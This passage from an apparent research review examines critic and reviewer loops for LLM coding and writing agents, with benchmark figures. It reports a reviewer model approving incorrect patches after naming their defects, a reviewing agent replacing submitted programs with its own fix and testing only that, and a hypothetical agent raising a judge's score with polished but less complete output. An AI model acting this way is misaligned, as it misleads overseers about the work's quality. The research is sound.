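Vasudev and colleagues explain the contrast with the same gain-and-loss formula. In a pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the critic rescued 12% of failing runs and disrupted 56% of successful ones, so it should help only if more than 82% of runs fail, and about 89% did. They sensibly recommend such a pilot before any deployment, though with so few successful runs the estimated disruption rate is rough. Both rates are probably also too high, because a disruption means that one run succeeded without the critic and a separate run failed with it, and some pairs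 of runs would have differed anyway.

Better predictions wouldn't have helped much. On HotPotQA, interrupting Qwen at random, as often as the critic did, lowered its success from 57% to 49%. Interrupting when the critic chose to lowered it to 51%, so the interruption itself seems to have done most of the harm. Even a perfect critic, intervening only in runs that were going to fail, would have added just 4 to 8 points. More detailed advice could also make results worse. When an explanation replaced the standard warning, MiniMax's success fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

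*Opera* (Mei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a critic for coding agents that was designed with this danger in mind. The critic checks the agent's work every few steps and after notable events, such as a repeated error or a claim to have finished. It either lets the agent continue or raises a single issue, with evidence, the smallest sufficient correction and a test for whether the problem is solved. A separate model call, the audit, can block the message if the evidence doesn't support it. Only one issue can be open at a time. The critic may change its advice on that issue but not the test, and a second audit has to confirm that the work meets the test before the issue closes.

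The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3.8-27B solved on three coding benchmarks, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the critic.

| Set-up | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 65.9 | 75.3 | 32.4 |
| Full system | 73.8 | 79.3 | 41.3 |
| Without audits | 68.5 | 78.3 | 36.9 |
| Only issues about edits | 71.9 | 79.0 | 40.1 |
| All other issues | 70.2 | 78.3 | 39.5 |

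Removing the audits eliminated about two-thirds of the gain on Terminal-Bench and half on DeepSWE. The types of issue the critic could raise mattered less, and on SWE-Bench Pro all the differences between versions were within the variation between runs. Mei and colleagues didn't test a version that raised several issues at once, so the results are stronger evidence for checking a finding before delivering it than for raising one issue at a time.

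Part of the gain may come from GPT-5.6 Sol being stronger than the agent it advised. But Qwen also gained 6.2 points on DeepSWE when it served as its own critic, which took extra computation. Like Vasudev and colleagues, Mei and colleagues found losses alongside the gains. Stronger agents solved more tasks they had never solved alone, but also failed more often on tasks they had always solved, possibly because they follow advice more readily.

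### Why approval is weak evidence

All these studies measured success with tests or known answers. Some teams instead cite the reviewer's rising approval rate. *CAF-Gen* (Baba and Chudziak, 2026) uses a loop of two agents, both running Gemini 2.5 Pro, to turn 402 annotated essays into formal maps of their arguments. One agent creates each map and the other reviews it. The reviewer approved 34.6% of the maps on first review and 91.3% within five rounds, which Baba and Chudziak take as evidence that the refinement works.

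The approval rate could have risen almost as much even if the maps had not improved. If the reviewer approved each map with probability 0.346, regardless of its quality, the chance of at least one approval in five rounds would be 1 − 0.654⁵, or 88%. The approval rate can't rule out random approval, though the reviewer's specific objections make it unlikely.

Baba and Chudziak also compared the approved maps with the original annotations. The maps kept 99.1% of the original links between statements, but only 67.1% of their links were in the original. Some of the additions may be valid. The comparison leaves out the features the loop was meant to add, such as the type of each argument, because no large set of correct answers exists for them. It also covers only approved maps, so it can't show whether they were better than the first drafts.

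A reviewer may approve work after describing what is wrong with it. In *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), Claude Haiku at a high effort setting accepted 28 incorrect patches, and it identified the defect in 16 of those reviews. The model may have treated the missing behaviour as something the task didn't require. A loop that waits only for approval would have stopped with these defects unfixed.

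Prose is harder to check than code, and a reviewer's score can mix up different qualities. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations*, Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori (2026) had several agents list the weaknesses of scientific papers. A judge scored each list for qualities such as soundness, depth and originality, and sent low-scoring lists back to be redone. The researchers separately measured coverage, which is how many of the weaknesses named by the papers' authors and human reviewers also appeared in the lists. With GPT-4o mini, the full system raised coverage by 15.5% over a single prompt.

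The separate measure matters because a review can become more polished while covering fewer weaknesses. An agent could raise its score by replacing three specific weaknesses with one elegant paragraph that covers only one of them. However, the comparison doesn't show how much the judge helped, since the full system also had more agents and access to related papers.

When the work can be run, running it gives a much clearer answer. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a loop that translates finished programs back into a form that a compiler can process. Over five rounds, the share of translations that ran correctly rose from 56.9% to 94.5%. Their textual similarity to the reference version stayed at about 51%, so anyone judging by that measure would have seen no progress.

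Tests can mislead too, especially if a model wrote them. In an example from *ExeCRE* (2026), a correct solution to a programming puzzle failed a generated test because the program that produced the expected answer was unreliable. Discarding tests from unreliable programs prevented many such needless corrections. Letting the reviewer run code is not enough either. Farrag gave a coding agent that option, and in 168 of the 171 reviews in which it used commands, it replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix.

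### What happens when the requests conflict

None of these experiments deliberately gave an author agent contradictory requests and measured the effect on the work. Wang-Lin and colleagues came closest, observing loops in which a model undid its own edits and some programs alternated between passing and failing their tests. Zheng and colleagues tested whether reviewers report resolved defects as new, but no agent acted on those reports. Jiang and colleagues designed their experiment to exclude contradictions. The work by Imbue, Xiang, Vasudev and Mei concerns requests that were unnecessary, mistaken or badly carried out. It is relevant only because a reversal often involves such a request.

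One of Reitich's experiments suggests that input from a second model can make a model break more working programs when it revises them. The model revised 357 short programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 when it had only the task and the program, and 100 when it also had material from the second model.

The gain-and-loss formula gives a rough estimate of how reversals would affect the work. When a reviewer reverses an earlier request, the second change can bring back a fault that the first one repaired or remove a mistake that it introduced. Suppose reversals undo a fifth of all changes, good and bad alike. With r = 0.2, d = 0.05 and 60% of drafts correct, the gain from review shrinks from 5 points to 4. With 90% correct, the loss shrinks from 2.5 points to 2. Random reversals would therefore mostly waste rounds and pull the work back towards the first draft.

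Reversals would damage the work if they removed repairs more often than mistakes. That could happen when a repair's benefit isn't visible in the code. For example, a limit on retries looks unnecessary once the endless loop is gone. Each reversal also sends the fixer back into working code, where a fixer like Sonnet may rewrite more than the request requires.
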